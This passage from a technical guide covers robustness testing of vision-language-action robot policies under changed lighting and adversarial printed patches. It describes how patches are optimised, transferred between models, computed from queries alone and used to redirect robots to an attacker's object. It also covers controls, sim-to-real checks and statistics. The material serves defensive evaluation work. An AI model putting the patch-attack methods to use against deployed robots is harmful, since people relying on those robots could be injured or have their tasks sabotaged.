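| Red divided by 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 1, 1 |

Without correction, the circle lit by the spotlight is red. Dividing the red channel by four makes the circle white but turns the rest of the table cyan, and dividing it by two leaves both areas the wrong colour. No single exposure suits both areas either, because the circle receives twice as much light in total as the rest of the table. The spotlight also casts a shadow that moves with the arm, and no global factor can remove it.

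Mixed lighting also occurs without an attacker. *Revisiting Image Fusion for Multi-Illuminant White-Balance Correction* (2025) gives the example of a room lit by lamps and a window. A robot on a café counter may have daylight on its left and a warm pendant lamp on its right, so its tests should include that combination as well as uniform dimming.

Strongly coloured light can also make a task impossible. In pure red light, a red ball and a white ball both look red, and a blue one looks nearly black. Jin and colleagues found that objects can almost vanish when the light matches their colour. If the instruction depends on colour, a person who sees only the camera's images should attempt the task too, to check that it is still possible. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested several policies on a real robot under coloured light, and performance suffered particularly on the two tasks that required the robot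 to find specific blocks.

### A repair that taught the policy to ignore colour

The obvious remedy is to train with randomly altered colours. Watanabe and colleagues retrained SmolVLA on images with any shift of hue, saturation from zero to four times normal, and brightness from 0.2 to 3 times normal. They also varied contrast and sharpness slightly. In simulation, this seemed to solve the problem. Under the optimised spotlight, success rose from zero to 78.8% on Spatial, 93.2% on Object and 47.2% on Long, close to the rates without a spotlight.

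They then removed all colour from the test images. The retrained policy scored 80.1% on Spatial, about the same as its 79.4% in colour. The original policy fell from 81.2% to 0%. LIBERO's tasks rarely require the robot to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour, so a policy can do well on them without using colour.

This grayscale test is easy to run, but it is informative only when the policy succeeds, which shows that the policy doesn't need colour for the task. If the policy fails, it may have been using colour properly, or grey images may be too unlike its training data.

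Watanabe and colleagues tested the real arm on a task that depends on colour. The robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed, with 80 attempts per condition. They also tried a gentler method, ChromaGuard, which makes the same random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but never changes the hue.

| SmolVLA's training | Normal light | Spotlight |
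|---|---|---|
| Original images | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colours altered | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard (hue kept) | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The 48.8% success rate corresponds to 39 successes in 80 attempts. In 37 of the 41 failures, the robot grasped the ball of the wrong colour, so it chose the right colour about as often as it would have by guessing. The original policy made that mistake twice in 80 attempts, and the ChromaGuard policy never made it in normal light. The 88.8% success rate shows that the task remained feasible under the spotlight.

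ChromaGuard is about as robust as full colour changes on tasks where colour doesn't matter. On the red-ball task, both reached 67.5% success under the spotlight with SmolVLA and 77.5% with π0.5. Keeping the hue fixed also helped on a harder task with a red and a pink object, where ChromaGuard scored 82.5% in normal light, compared with 65.0% for the original policy and 50.0% for the one with full colour changes. ChromaGuard still needs wide changes to the other properties, since success on the red-and-blue task under the spotlight dropped to 45.0% with narrower ranges of saturation and brightness.

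ChromaGuard can't restore a policy's ability to use colour if the policy never had it. π0.5 scored 47.5% on the red-and-blue task with its original training, 40.0% with all colours altered and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. The original version took the wrong ball in 35 of its 42 failures, so it seems to have been guessing from the start. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause. A tester should check that a policy can use colour in nominal conditions before attributing failures to the light or the repair.

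### Increasing the shift in steps

A tester should change the light in steps, as with any other factor. In *ChunkVLA-AM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA-OFT on a robot that moves parts at a 3D-printing station, and described each lighting condition by the image's mean brightness. The predicted positions were off by 4.0 mm at the baseline brightness of 109, 4.3 mm at 30 and 5.2 mm at 190. Warm and cold lamps hardly changed the error.

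Measuring brightness in the image avoids the problem with lux, but the reported errors are in predicted movements along recorded paths. The robot didn't act on the predictions under changed light, so its errors couldn't build up. In a finer sweep over 181 brightness levels, the measured brightness always stayed within 0.08 of its target on the 0–255 scale. Lamps can hardly be controlled that precisely, so the sweep probably edited image pixels rather than changing the lighting.

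In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) varied the lighting in steps and tested policies in real robot attempts. They trained the policies, which aren't VLAs, with HIL-SERL, a method that uses reinforcement learning on the robot itself while a person steps in to correct mistakes. The policies succeed almost every time at the workstation where they learned, but different lamps and window light a few metres away can make them fail.

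The team tested four tasks with a wrist camera on a Franka arm and increased the change of light from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. The conditions included spotlights and light from windows. Most methods lost success fairly steadily as the change grew. At 60%, with 60 attempts per entry, the results were:

| Method | Memory module | USB plug | Wiping | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 43% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
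| IBRL (imitation plus reinforcement learning) | 37% | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| ACT | 30% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| RoHIL | 100% | 100% | 87% | 83% |

RoHIL stayed near 100% on the USB plug throughout the sweep and lost only a little on the other tasks at the largest changes. The other methods' ranking depends on the task. IBRL is far ahead of HIL-SERL on the USB plug but slightly behind it on the memory module, so a single task is a poor basis for choosing between them.

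In the USB plug task, the original policy failed because of glare on the gripper's jaws. Random changes to brightness or colour don't produce glare in the right place. RoHIL instead uses a video model to re-render recorded attempts under four other lighting environments, with new shadows and highlights. It keeps the recorded actions and rewards, so the training needs no further robot time.

Zhang and colleagues found that relit images alone weren't enough. Without either the robot's own attempts under the original light or two penalties that keep the new policy close to the old one, success on the USB plug task was only 33% in the original light and 57% in changed light. With both included, it was 100% in each, over 30 attempts. They chose the share of original images and the length of training using results on this same task, so its perfect score is probably a little optimistic. The other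 three tasks used the same settings and are better evidence.

The sweep's percentage scale is specific to this set-up. A tester in another building can't reproduce a 60% change from one workstation's light without also having the lamp positions, the camera settings and the brightness of the images at each step.

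## Testing printed patches

A leaflet on the table does not change the light or the camera, and the task remains as feasible as before unless the leaflet covers something the robot needs to see. Testers use printed pictures for two reasons. Some want to know whether clutter disturbs the policy, so they use an ordinary picture, such as a menu or a magazine page, and vary only its position. Others want to know whether someone could deliberately make the robot fail, so they use an optimiser to compute a picture meant to disturb the policy.

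The clutter test, which uses an ordinary picture, belongs with the other tests of operating conditions. Placing the picture at random gives a baseline, and searching over positions, as Eva-VLA does, gives the worst position found. The failure rate with a computed picture estimates what an attacker with specific knowledge could achieve. The owner of a robot in a locked factory cell may need only the clutter test, while a café whose customers can leave things on the counter may want both tests.

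Clutter alone can considerably raise a policy's failure rate. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) pasted an ordinary picture into simulated camera images as a control for their computed ones. OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO rose from 23.5% to 39.5%, and its rate on the Object suite rose from 11.6% to 38.0%. π0-fast's failure rate rose less, from 14.5% to 20.8%.

### What the optimiser maximises

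A computed patch is a single image of limited area. The optimiser pastes it into many recorded camera frames at a random position, scale and angle, and measures how much it disturbs the policy's actions. It then changes the patch to increase the average effect. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

p* = the patch p with area(p) ≤ A that maximises E[ J(π(paste(x, p, T))) ]

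Here A is the area limit, x is a frame, T is a random placement, π is the policy and E is the average over frames and placements. J measures the harm, for instance as the distance between the predicted and correct actions. If the attacker wants a particular movement, J instead measures how close the predicted action is to that movement.

The averaging is necessary because nobody can adjust a print once it is on the table. Suppose one patch shifts the predicted gripper position by 10 cm from one exact viewpoint and by 1 cm from four others, while a second patch shifts it by 4 cm from all five. The first averages 2.8 cm and the second 4 cm, so the optimiser selects the second. Optimising for the first viewpoint alone would have selected the first patch, which stops working when someone lays it down slightly askew. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea for their 3D-printed turtle. Averaging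 protects only against the kinds of change it includes, so a patch optimised in constant light may fail when the light changes.

A patch with a high average effect on recorded frames doesn't necessarily make the robot fail its task, because the robot works in a closed loop. In an example from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, three of four image perturbations matched the attacker's intended actions better than the fourth on recorded frames, but only the fourth worked once the robot was moving. Testers therefore have to judge a patch by complete rollouts.

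The definition of "attack success rate" also differs between papers. Han and colleagues count every failed rollout, so OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 23.5% even without a patch. Ye and colleagues count only rollouts in which the robot completes the attacker's task instead of the user's, which is much harder to cause.

### Access to the weights, or to a related model

Taowen Wang and colleagues began this line of work with *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), which appeared at ICCV in 2025. They proposed an objective that pushes the policy's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, assuming an attacker with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues later re-ran these methods against OpenVLA in simulation, with patches covering about 5% of the image. The strongest method reduced average success from 76.5% to zero. A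 patch of random noise left it at 71.7%, so the drop came mostly from the patch's content rather than from covering part of the image.

Access to the weights is a realistic assumption for public models such as OpenVLA. Companies often train a public model further and keep the result private, so it matters whether a patch computed on the public model also works on the private one. Lu and colleagues tested this with patches computed on OpenVLA alone. The patches cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites from 98.25% to 5.75%, and that of versions trained on one suite each from 97% to 43.5%. Keeping the final weights secret is therefore poor protection when the base model is public.

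π0 has a different architecture and different training data, and its success fell only from 92% to 86%. Even this small drop may have little to do with the patch's content, because the transfer experiments had no random patch for comparison.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, included that control and found much stronger transfer. They computed a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. They placed the patch in the simulated scene as a 25 cm square under an object the robot had to move. The table gives success rates over 400 rollouts per policy and condition for one of their two versions of the patch.

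| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (weights known) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

For LaWAM, the random patch accounts for only 7 of the 57 points lost. For FastWAM, it accounts for more than half of the loss, and on the Spatial suite it did slightly more harm than the computed patch, leaving 55% success compared with 58%. The random column is needed to separate the effect of computing the patch from the damage that any colourful square can do.

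A patch's effect also depends on where it is placed. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same computed patch to three fixed spots on the table, π0 succeeded in 50% to 77% of rollouts, compared with 24.25% when the patch lay under the object. In tests on a real robot, Lu and colleagues found that the patch's position had no effect, but they based this on three qualitative trials.

In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu, Lin and colleagues put the patch under the second object. Only 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded, and in 253 of the 290 failures the robot still handled the first object correctly. An attacker could apparently choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the patch. But this experiment did not include a random patch for comparison. All six tasks come from the Long suite, where a random patch alone had cut π0's success from 85% to 44%. Any busy pattern under the second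 object might therefore have produced some of this selective effect.

### Access to outputs only

Han and colleagues also computed patches without using the policy's weights, by sending it images and instructions and reading the actions it returned. OpenVLA's average failure rate reached 86.0%, compared with 100% when they used the weights. π0-fast failed every rollout either way.

The attack needs only the policy's outputs, but its default budget was 204,800 queries per patch. At OpenVLA's six actions a second on a consumer graphics card, that would take about nine and a half hours. An attacker who owns the same robot or can rent access to its policy could run that many queries, but a customer at the counter couldn't. In a test with different budgets, using a sixteenth of the queries reduced the failure rate from 100% to 49%. A supplier who limits queries therefore weakens the attack but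 doesn't rule it out.

These patches also look fairly natural, because Han and colleagues searched among images that a picture-generating model can produce. Most earlier patches look like coloured noise, which staff might notice and remove. Simple image filters did little to counter the new patches. Under the strongest JPEG compression tested, OpenVLA still failed 90% of rollouts.

Results for TMA-NES, a simpler method that uses only the policy's outputs, show why an ordinary picture is needed as a control. TMA-NES produced a 42.3% failure rate on OpenVLA, which is 19 percentage points higher than with no patch but less than three points higher than with the ordinary picture.

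### A patch computed from the start of a rollout

An attacker may also see only part of what the robot does. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues (2026) computed each patch from the first few frames of a rollout, though they still had access to information from inside the model. OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO was 58.7% with 10 frames and 81.0% with 30. Using 40 frames did not increase it further.

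In these simulations, each patch appeared in the rest of the rollout it was computed for. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so a real attacker could hardly compute, print and place it before the robot finished. A printed patch would therefore have to work in later attempts, where the objects may be in different places.

The simulated results are also hard to interpret because they lack a failure rate without a patch. One of the older methods, given 10 frames on the Long suite, has a failure rate of 12.0%, while Han and colleagues report 46.3% for OpenVLA on that suite with no patch. The two studies evidently differ in which rollouts they count or in some other part of the set-up, so the 46.3% can't serve as the missing baseline.

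### Making the robot do something else

Stopping a robot from finishing its task is easier than making it carry out a different one. Ye and colleagues attempted the harder goal with a method called TRACO, which requires access to the policy's weights. TRACO repeatedly runs the robot with the current patch, records where the arm goes, and computes the actions the policy would take from those positions if given the attacker's instruction. It then adjusts the patch to make the policy produce those actions under the user's instruction.

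Across five policies on LIBERO, TRACO's patches redirected the robot in 53.5% of rollouts, compared with 46.6% for a simpler method that relies on fixed recordings and 0% for random noise. The simpler method did better on one of the five policies, succeeding in 23.6% of rollouts compared with 19.2% for TRACO.

Redirection depends on details that an attacker may not control. On the policy InstructVLA, which writes out its reasoning before acting, the best patch redirected 72.8% of rollouts. When the user rephrased the request, for example as "Grasp and lift the orange" instead of "pick orange", the rate fell to 19.6%. On a variant of InstructVLA that skips the written reasoning and also receives the arm's measured position, no patch redirected more than 12% of rollouts.

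The 12% counts only rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task, so it doesn't contradict the strong transfer that Lu and colleagues found. A patch that no longer steers the robot to the wrong object may still stop it from picking up the right one. To know whether the robot remains usable, a tester also needs the success rate on the user's task.

### After the patch is gone

Someone may notice a printed patch and remove it while the robot is working. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenVLA-OFT could still complete its task after the patch was removed. In simulation, they waited until the patch had begun to change the robot's actions more than a random patch does, left it in place for five more action chunks (two seconds), and then removed it. The policy had the rest of its normal time limit to finish.

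They compared the computed patch with three other disturbances. One was a random patch of the same size in the same place. The other two added random errors to the robot's movements, as large as those the computed patch caused, one in a new direction each time and the other always in the same direction.

| Disturbance before removal | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
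| Random errors, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random errors, one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Computed patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The computed patch led the arm into positions from which the policy rarely finished the task, and the size of the errors doesn't explain this. No object left the workspace and every failed rollout ran out of time, so a longer limit might have allowed some of them to succeed.

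Anyone repeating this test must check that a restored simulation continues exactly as the original did. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard snapshot omits some of the simulation's state, including the gripper's internal command, and that this omission can change the robot's next action.

Both the timing and the type of retraining affect how well a policy recovers from a patch attack. Wu and colleagues gave the policy extra training on scenes reached under attack, then switched to the retrained version during the rollout, with the patch still visible. On the Long suite, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when they switched after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when they switched after five. Ordinary fine-tuning on patched images worked about equally well, while training on general image distortions brought no improvement.

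Some patches have effects that are easier to undo. Han and colleagues used a printed patch to stop a real Franka arm. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. The policy could continue, probably because stopping had left the arm in a familiar position.

### Results from real prints

Results labelled "physical" in a table may not come from printed patches. Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both use that label for patches they computed on a model trained with real-world recordings and then pasted into simulated images. The 40.25% success rate that Lu and colleagues list under "physical" for OpenVLA-OFT is therefore a simulator result.

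Far fewer results come from real prints. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with an 18 cm print on a rigid support, 50 attempts per condition and OpenVLA controlling the arm. With the print in place, success fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. These drops are far too large to be chance. But the team didn't test a blank or ordinary print on the support, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the computed pattern.

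Ye and colleagues tested whether a print on the wall could redirect an SO-101 arm. The user told the robot to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. Without a patch, the robot followed the user's instruction in all 15 attempts. It took the watch in 8 of 15 attempts with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with the simpler method's patch. A print can therefore redirect a real robot, but this is weak evidence that TRACO is better than the simpler method, because a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.26). With so few attempts, TRACO's true success rate could be from about 30% to 75%.

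A missing control print matters less here than in the test by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues. A blank sheet might well make a robot miss the bee, but is unlikely to make the robot pick up the watch so often.

The remaining printed tests mostly show that failures can occur. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time. Han and colleagues demonstrated the stopping patch without saying how many attempts they made. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that both versions of their patch disrupted a real robot, but they give the details in a supplement.

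### What a patch loses in print

A digitally pasted patch reaches the policy with exactly the colours the optimiser chose. A printer can't reproduce many of the saturated colours a screen can show, and the robot's camera changes the colours again through its exposure and white balance. Ye and colleagues photographed a printed colour chart with the robot's camera to predict these changes while computing the patch. Without such a correction, a patch may fail only because its colours changed, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the policy is robust.

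When a lamp reflects off glossy paper into the camera, the glare turns part of the picture white and hides it. The glare moves when the lamp or the camera does. Matt paper reduces the problem. The report should state the paper, the printer and the position of the lamps, because a patch that fails on glossy paper may work on matt.

The viewing angle affects how much of the image the patch occupies. If a camera's 224-pixel image covers 60 degrees, a 25 cm square facing it from a metre away is about 48 pixels wide and fills nearly 5% of the image. If the square lies flat on a table and the camera looks down at 30 degrees, the square appears about half as tall and fills about 2.3%. Lu and colleagues found that shrinking a transferred patch from 5% to 3% of the image raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 61.5% to 79.75%. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues mounted their printed patch facing the camera,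 which favours the attacker, and a patch lying on a table would probably be less effective.

The arm can also cover the patch, often just as the gripper reaches the object. A patch simply pasted into the image covers everything behind it, including the arm. Wu and colleagues kept their patch at the same place in the images from both the scene camera and the wrist camera. A printed sheet on a table can't stay in one place in the wrist camera's image, because that camera moves. They state that their results concern only digital patches. Liu, Lin and colleagues instead placed the patch in the simulated scene, so that perspective and occlusion were correct in both views. But their patch had no thickness or friction, while a real sheet under a bowl can slide or catch on the gripper.

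### Controls for a printed patch

A test of a printed patch needs at least four conditions: no sheet, a blank sheet, an ordinary picture and the computed patch. The three sheets should have the same size, paper and position.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Blank sheet and no sheet | covering the table, getting in the gripper's way, changing the camera's exposure |
| Ordinary picture and blank sheet | adding edges, colours and recognisable things |
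| Computed patch and ordinary picture | the computed content |

The blank sheet matters because a large white area can make an automatic camera darken the whole image. The tester should interleave the conditions and use several ordinary pictures, since a single one might resemble an object in the task. The tester should also repeat the feasibility check with the sheet in place.

A random-patch control from another study can't replace one run in the same setup as the printed patch. On the Long suite, Lu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 53.7% to 51.6%. Wu and colleagues tested a random patch of the same size on the same policy and suite, and the success rate fell from 54.2% to 24.2%. The patch's position or its particular random pattern may explain the difference, and either could change again on another table.

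The tester should save the robot's camera images from every condition. If the computed patch has no effect, these images will show whether it was visible, in focus and roughly the right colour. If it was washed out or hidden behind the arm for most of the rollout, the test gives little evidence of how the policy would respond to a better print.

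## Confirming simulated failures on a physical robot

Most of the failures described so far happened in a simulator, so they are only predictions about the real robot. Simulation can be wrong in two ways. The real robot may succeed where the simulated one failed, so engineers spend time on an unnecessary repair. It may also fail in conditions that looked safe in simulation, and then the owner discovers the failure in use. To find the second kind of error, testers have to run the real robot in conditions where the simulated policy succeeded, not only in those where it failed.

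### Why simulated and real results differ

Rendered images differ from camera images in texture, noise and reflections, so a policy trained on real recordings may do badly in a simulator before anyone changes the scene. LIBERO policies learned their tasks from rendered images alone and would probably fail on a real table even with the scene unchanged. Testers therefore usually train a new copy on real demonstrations. The hardware test then shows whether the same change harms a similar policy, which is weaker evidence than a failure of the original policy. Zhao and colleagues ran simulator-trained policies on a real arm, but they didn't physically rebuild the scenes from their search, so their trials don't confirm any particular simulated failure.

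Simulated contact is also approximate, which matters most in tasks with little room for error. *X2Real* (2026) ran a policy trained on real demonstrations in simulated copies of its tasks. Simulated scores correlated well with real ones, at 0.84, but the simulated robot did badly on three precision tasks. In one simulated task, a failed attempt to put down a pair of glasses could fold the legs, and the policy couldn't handle folded glasses. The robot can also behave differently in simulation even when success rates are similar. With a bowl and a spoon, the policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but *X2Real* describes the real and simulated robots as completing the task in different ways.

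A test that varies only what the camera sees will miss failures caused by contact. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to plug in a network cable. Their best point-cloud policy still made 80–100% of its insertions under changed lighting, a changed background, sunlight and a move to another site. With a tighter socket, it succeeded at most 40% of the time.

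Camera processing can make a simulator predict too many failures or too few. A simulator without automatic exposure will predict failures in dim rooms that a real camera would prevent, as Cowling's cameras probably did. In *RoboLab* (2026), policies tested in simulation still succeeded in 90–100% of attempts when the light's intensity changed by a factor of up to 500. A real camera may not be able to compensate for that much change, so the result needs checking on hardware before anyone relies on it.

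### Choosing and rebuilding the configurations

A modest hardware test for the café robot could look like this:

| Condition | Attempts | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 40 | the success rate that the others have to be compared with |
| First searched configuration | 40 | whether this failure is real |
| Second searched configuration | 40 | whether this failure is real |
| Random configurations, a new one each time | 40 | the random baseline, and failures that the simulator missed |

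At three minutes per attempt, including resetting the scene, this takes eight hours. Most of the random configurations will be uneventful, but the tester needs them to tell whether the search found anything worse than ordinary variation would produce. Watanabe and colleagues' real-arm test of the spotlight lacked this comparison. If moving the lamp and camera 40 times takes too long, eight random configurations with five attempts each are a reasonable compromise, though they cover less of the range.

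Before building a configuration found by a search, the tester should rerun it in the simulator with new random seeds. A search picks the worst of many noisy results, and some of those are due to chance. For example, if a policy fails 20% of the time in every configuration and a search tests each of 800 configurations four times, about one configuration will fail all four tests by chance (800 × 0.2⁴ = 1.3).

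The tester should also simulate nearby configurations. If a lamp causes failures in simulation only between 12 and 15 degrees, and the lamp stand can be set only to within 3 degrees, the physical robot may succeed just because the lamp was in the wrong place. A failure that persists across the whole range of likely placement errors is a better candidate for testing on hardware.

To rebuild the configuration, the tester can measure the lamp's position from the robot's base, take a lux reading at the table and find the camera's position with a calibration board. The tester can then compare a real image with the simulated one as a last check. The real-robot tests in *Where Success Breaks* (2026) used 560 lux from one side, compared with 980 lux in the training data. Because the light level was measured, another lab could at least approximate it. But the tests also changed the tablecloth, the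 background and the objects' positions, so a failure couldn't be traced to the light.

### Running and scoring the attempts

The tester should interleave the conditions by working in rounds, with one attempt per condition in each round, in random order. If the tester runs all the nominal attempts in the morning and all the spotlight attempts in the afternoon, a change in daylight or a worn gripper pad will look like an effect of the spotlight.

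Every condition within a round should use the same object placement. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses one fixed set of starting configurations in simulation and on the robot, which removes differences in their difficulty from the comparison. Tape marks on the table or a transparent overlay of the reference image make it practical to reproduce the placements.

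With matched placements, the tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the placements where the two conditions had different outcomes. Suppose 14 of 40 placements succeeded only in nominal conditions and 3 only under the spotlight. If the spotlight made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Matching removes differences between placements but not the policy's randomness, which was large in Cowling's accidental repeat.

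The person scoring the attempts shouldn't know which condition was tested, but a magenta table would reveal it. After each attempt, an assistant can therefore switch the lamp back to normal, remove any printed sheet and photograph the result with a separate fixed camera. The scorer then judges the photographs in random order. If success also depends on what happened during the attempt, such as whether the arm hit a bottle, the assistant has to record that according to a written rule.

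Testers have to fix the success criterion before the first attempt, including the time limit and how to score attempts that someone has to stop. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, count an attempt as a failure if it ends in unsafe motion, a severe collision or an invalid robot state. Without this rule, a tester could discard the most dangerous attempts as technical faults. Abbas and colleagues also record whether the hand missed the connector, closed on it, pulled it out or plugged it in. Stages like these help confirm a simulated failure. For example, if the simulated gripper closed beside the bowl but the real one grasps the bowl and then drops it, the real robot has failed for a different reason.

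### How many attempts

Reports of real-robot tests often rely on ten attempts per condition, which is enough to confirm a collapse in performance but very little else. The usual way to show this is the Clopper-Pearson interval. The interval leaves out any true success rate that would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of producing one at least as low.

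For zero successes, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 0.088

SmolVLA's 0 successes in 40 under the real spotlight therefore mean that its true success rate there was probably below 8.8%. Other results give these intervals:

| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
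|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 0 of 40 | 0–8.8% |
| 28 of 40 | 53–83% |

Ten successes in ten attempts are thus compatible with a policy that fails almost a third of the time.

Detecting a drop is harder than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the changed condition had no effect. If a policy succeeds in seven of ten nominal attempts, a drop to two in ten under changed conditions isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.07), but a drop to one in ten is (p = 0.02). So an experiment like Cowling's, with ten attempts per condition, has only about a 12% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 40%. Abbas and colleagues raised one system's insertion rate from 50% to 80% by adding demonstrations of recovery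 from mistakes, but that difference wasn't significant either.

The number of attempts should depend on the smallest drop in success rate that would change a decision. Ten attempts per condition will detect a drop from 70% to 10% about two-thirds of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 40% requires roughly 50 attempts per condition, and a drop from 70% to 60% requires about 375. Few labs will run that many, so hardware tests can confirm severe failures but will rarely show whether a policy is slightly worse in dim light.

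Two common shortcuts make the results look stronger than they are. One is checking the p-value after every attempt and stopping once it falls below 5%. Unless the test is designed for repeated checks, this produces far more than 5% false alarms. The other is trying several configurations on the robot and reporting the attempts from the worst one. The tester can use those attempts to choose a configuration, but should then measure its failure rate with new attempts.

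### RoboART: predicting failures from edited images

Real attempts are expensive, so it helps to know which conditions are worth testing. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a method developed at Google DeepMind for identifying them. It needs neither a simulator nor robot attempts in the changed conditions.

RoboART takes real camera images from the beginning of ordinary attempts. An image-editing model changes each one according to a written instruction, for example to add a person behind the table or make the lighting blue. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.

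The next step measures how unusual the edited image is to the policy. Let φ(o) be the list of numbers that the policy computes internally from an image o and its other inputs. RoboART finds the k ordinary images whose lists are most similar and averages the distances:

s(o) = average of 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) over the k nearest ordinary images oᵢ

An image counts as anomalous if s(o) exceeds a threshold τ. The predicted success rate under a change f is then

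predicted success = 1 − (share of edited images with s(o) > τ)

RoboART sets the threshold τ from the policy's known success rate in nominal conditions. If that rate is 65% and 99 ordinary images were held back from training, τ is the 65th smallest of their scores, so about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalous. If 80 of 100 images with blue light score above τ, RoboART predicts a success rate of 20%.

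The method assumes that policies fail more often when images look unusual. There is no strong reason why this should hold, since a policy can succeed on an unusual image and miss a grasp on an ordinary-looking one. Only hardware tests can establish whether it does, so Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 real attempts. They tested two grasping policies, both of which refine noise into movements, and one of which also uses a motion planner to bring the arm near the object. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of nominal attempts and then made at least 20 attempts in each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person nearby and a different table height.

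| | Policy with planner | Policy without planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, predicted and real | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in predicted success | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The first error is about as small as this experiment could show. With 20 attempts per condition, the measured success rates are off by about 5 to 9 points on average, so even a perfect prediction would show an error of that size. An error of 0.19, or 19 points, is too large to explain that way. Predictions with that much error can separate a harmless change from a ruinous one, but they can't tell whether a policy will succeed 50% or 65% of the time.

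RoboART's most useful prediction was that changing the height of the table would reduce success more than having a person stand at it. On the physical robot, success dropped from about 65% to about 10% when the height changed by a few centimetres, and hardly changed when the person was there. One might have expected the opposite ranking, because the training data included more than 3,000 grasps with objects in many places. However, the published instructions for the height edit recolour the mat before zooming in on the table, so the prediction may partly reflect the colour.

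Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 new demonstrations, or an hour's work, in each of the three conditions where the policy with the planner was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and the changed height. Further training on the new and old data raised success two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also raised success two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no demonstrations. They didn't compare this with training on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so the results show that varied data helps, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions well.

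Like any test that edits pixels, RoboART can produce images that don't match a real scene. Its light edits tint the image but don't move the shadows, and it edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object may not match between them. It uses only the first image of each attempt, so it can't detect glare that appears when the arm moves. It also can't detect changes that don't show in the image, such as a heavier mug or a tighter socket.

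Better editing alone may not make the predictions much more accurate. When Majumdar and colleagues used real first images from the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, although they had only about 20 images per condition. Abbas and colleagues similarly found that measures computed from recorded data were limited substitutes for robot attempts. Five of 67 measures tracked insertion success, and only within one family of policies. None of the 67 tracked how often the robot picked up the connector.

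### Agreement under changed conditions

Simulator developers usually report how well simulated and real success rates agree across policies or tasks. For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those from 752 real trials. This supports using the simulator to choose between policies in ordinary conditions. It doesn't show that moving a simulated camera by 10 degrees lowers success rates as much as moving a real one, because a simulator could rank policies perfectly in ordinary conditions and still mispredict how much each physical change affects them.

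Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If simulated success is always 20 points too low, the correlation is still 1. Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much real success differs between policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success from any policy that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and in 70%, 40% and 45% of simulated ones. The simulation swaps the last two, which really differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.067. MMRV doesn't detect constant errors either, so testers should also compare the success rates themselves.

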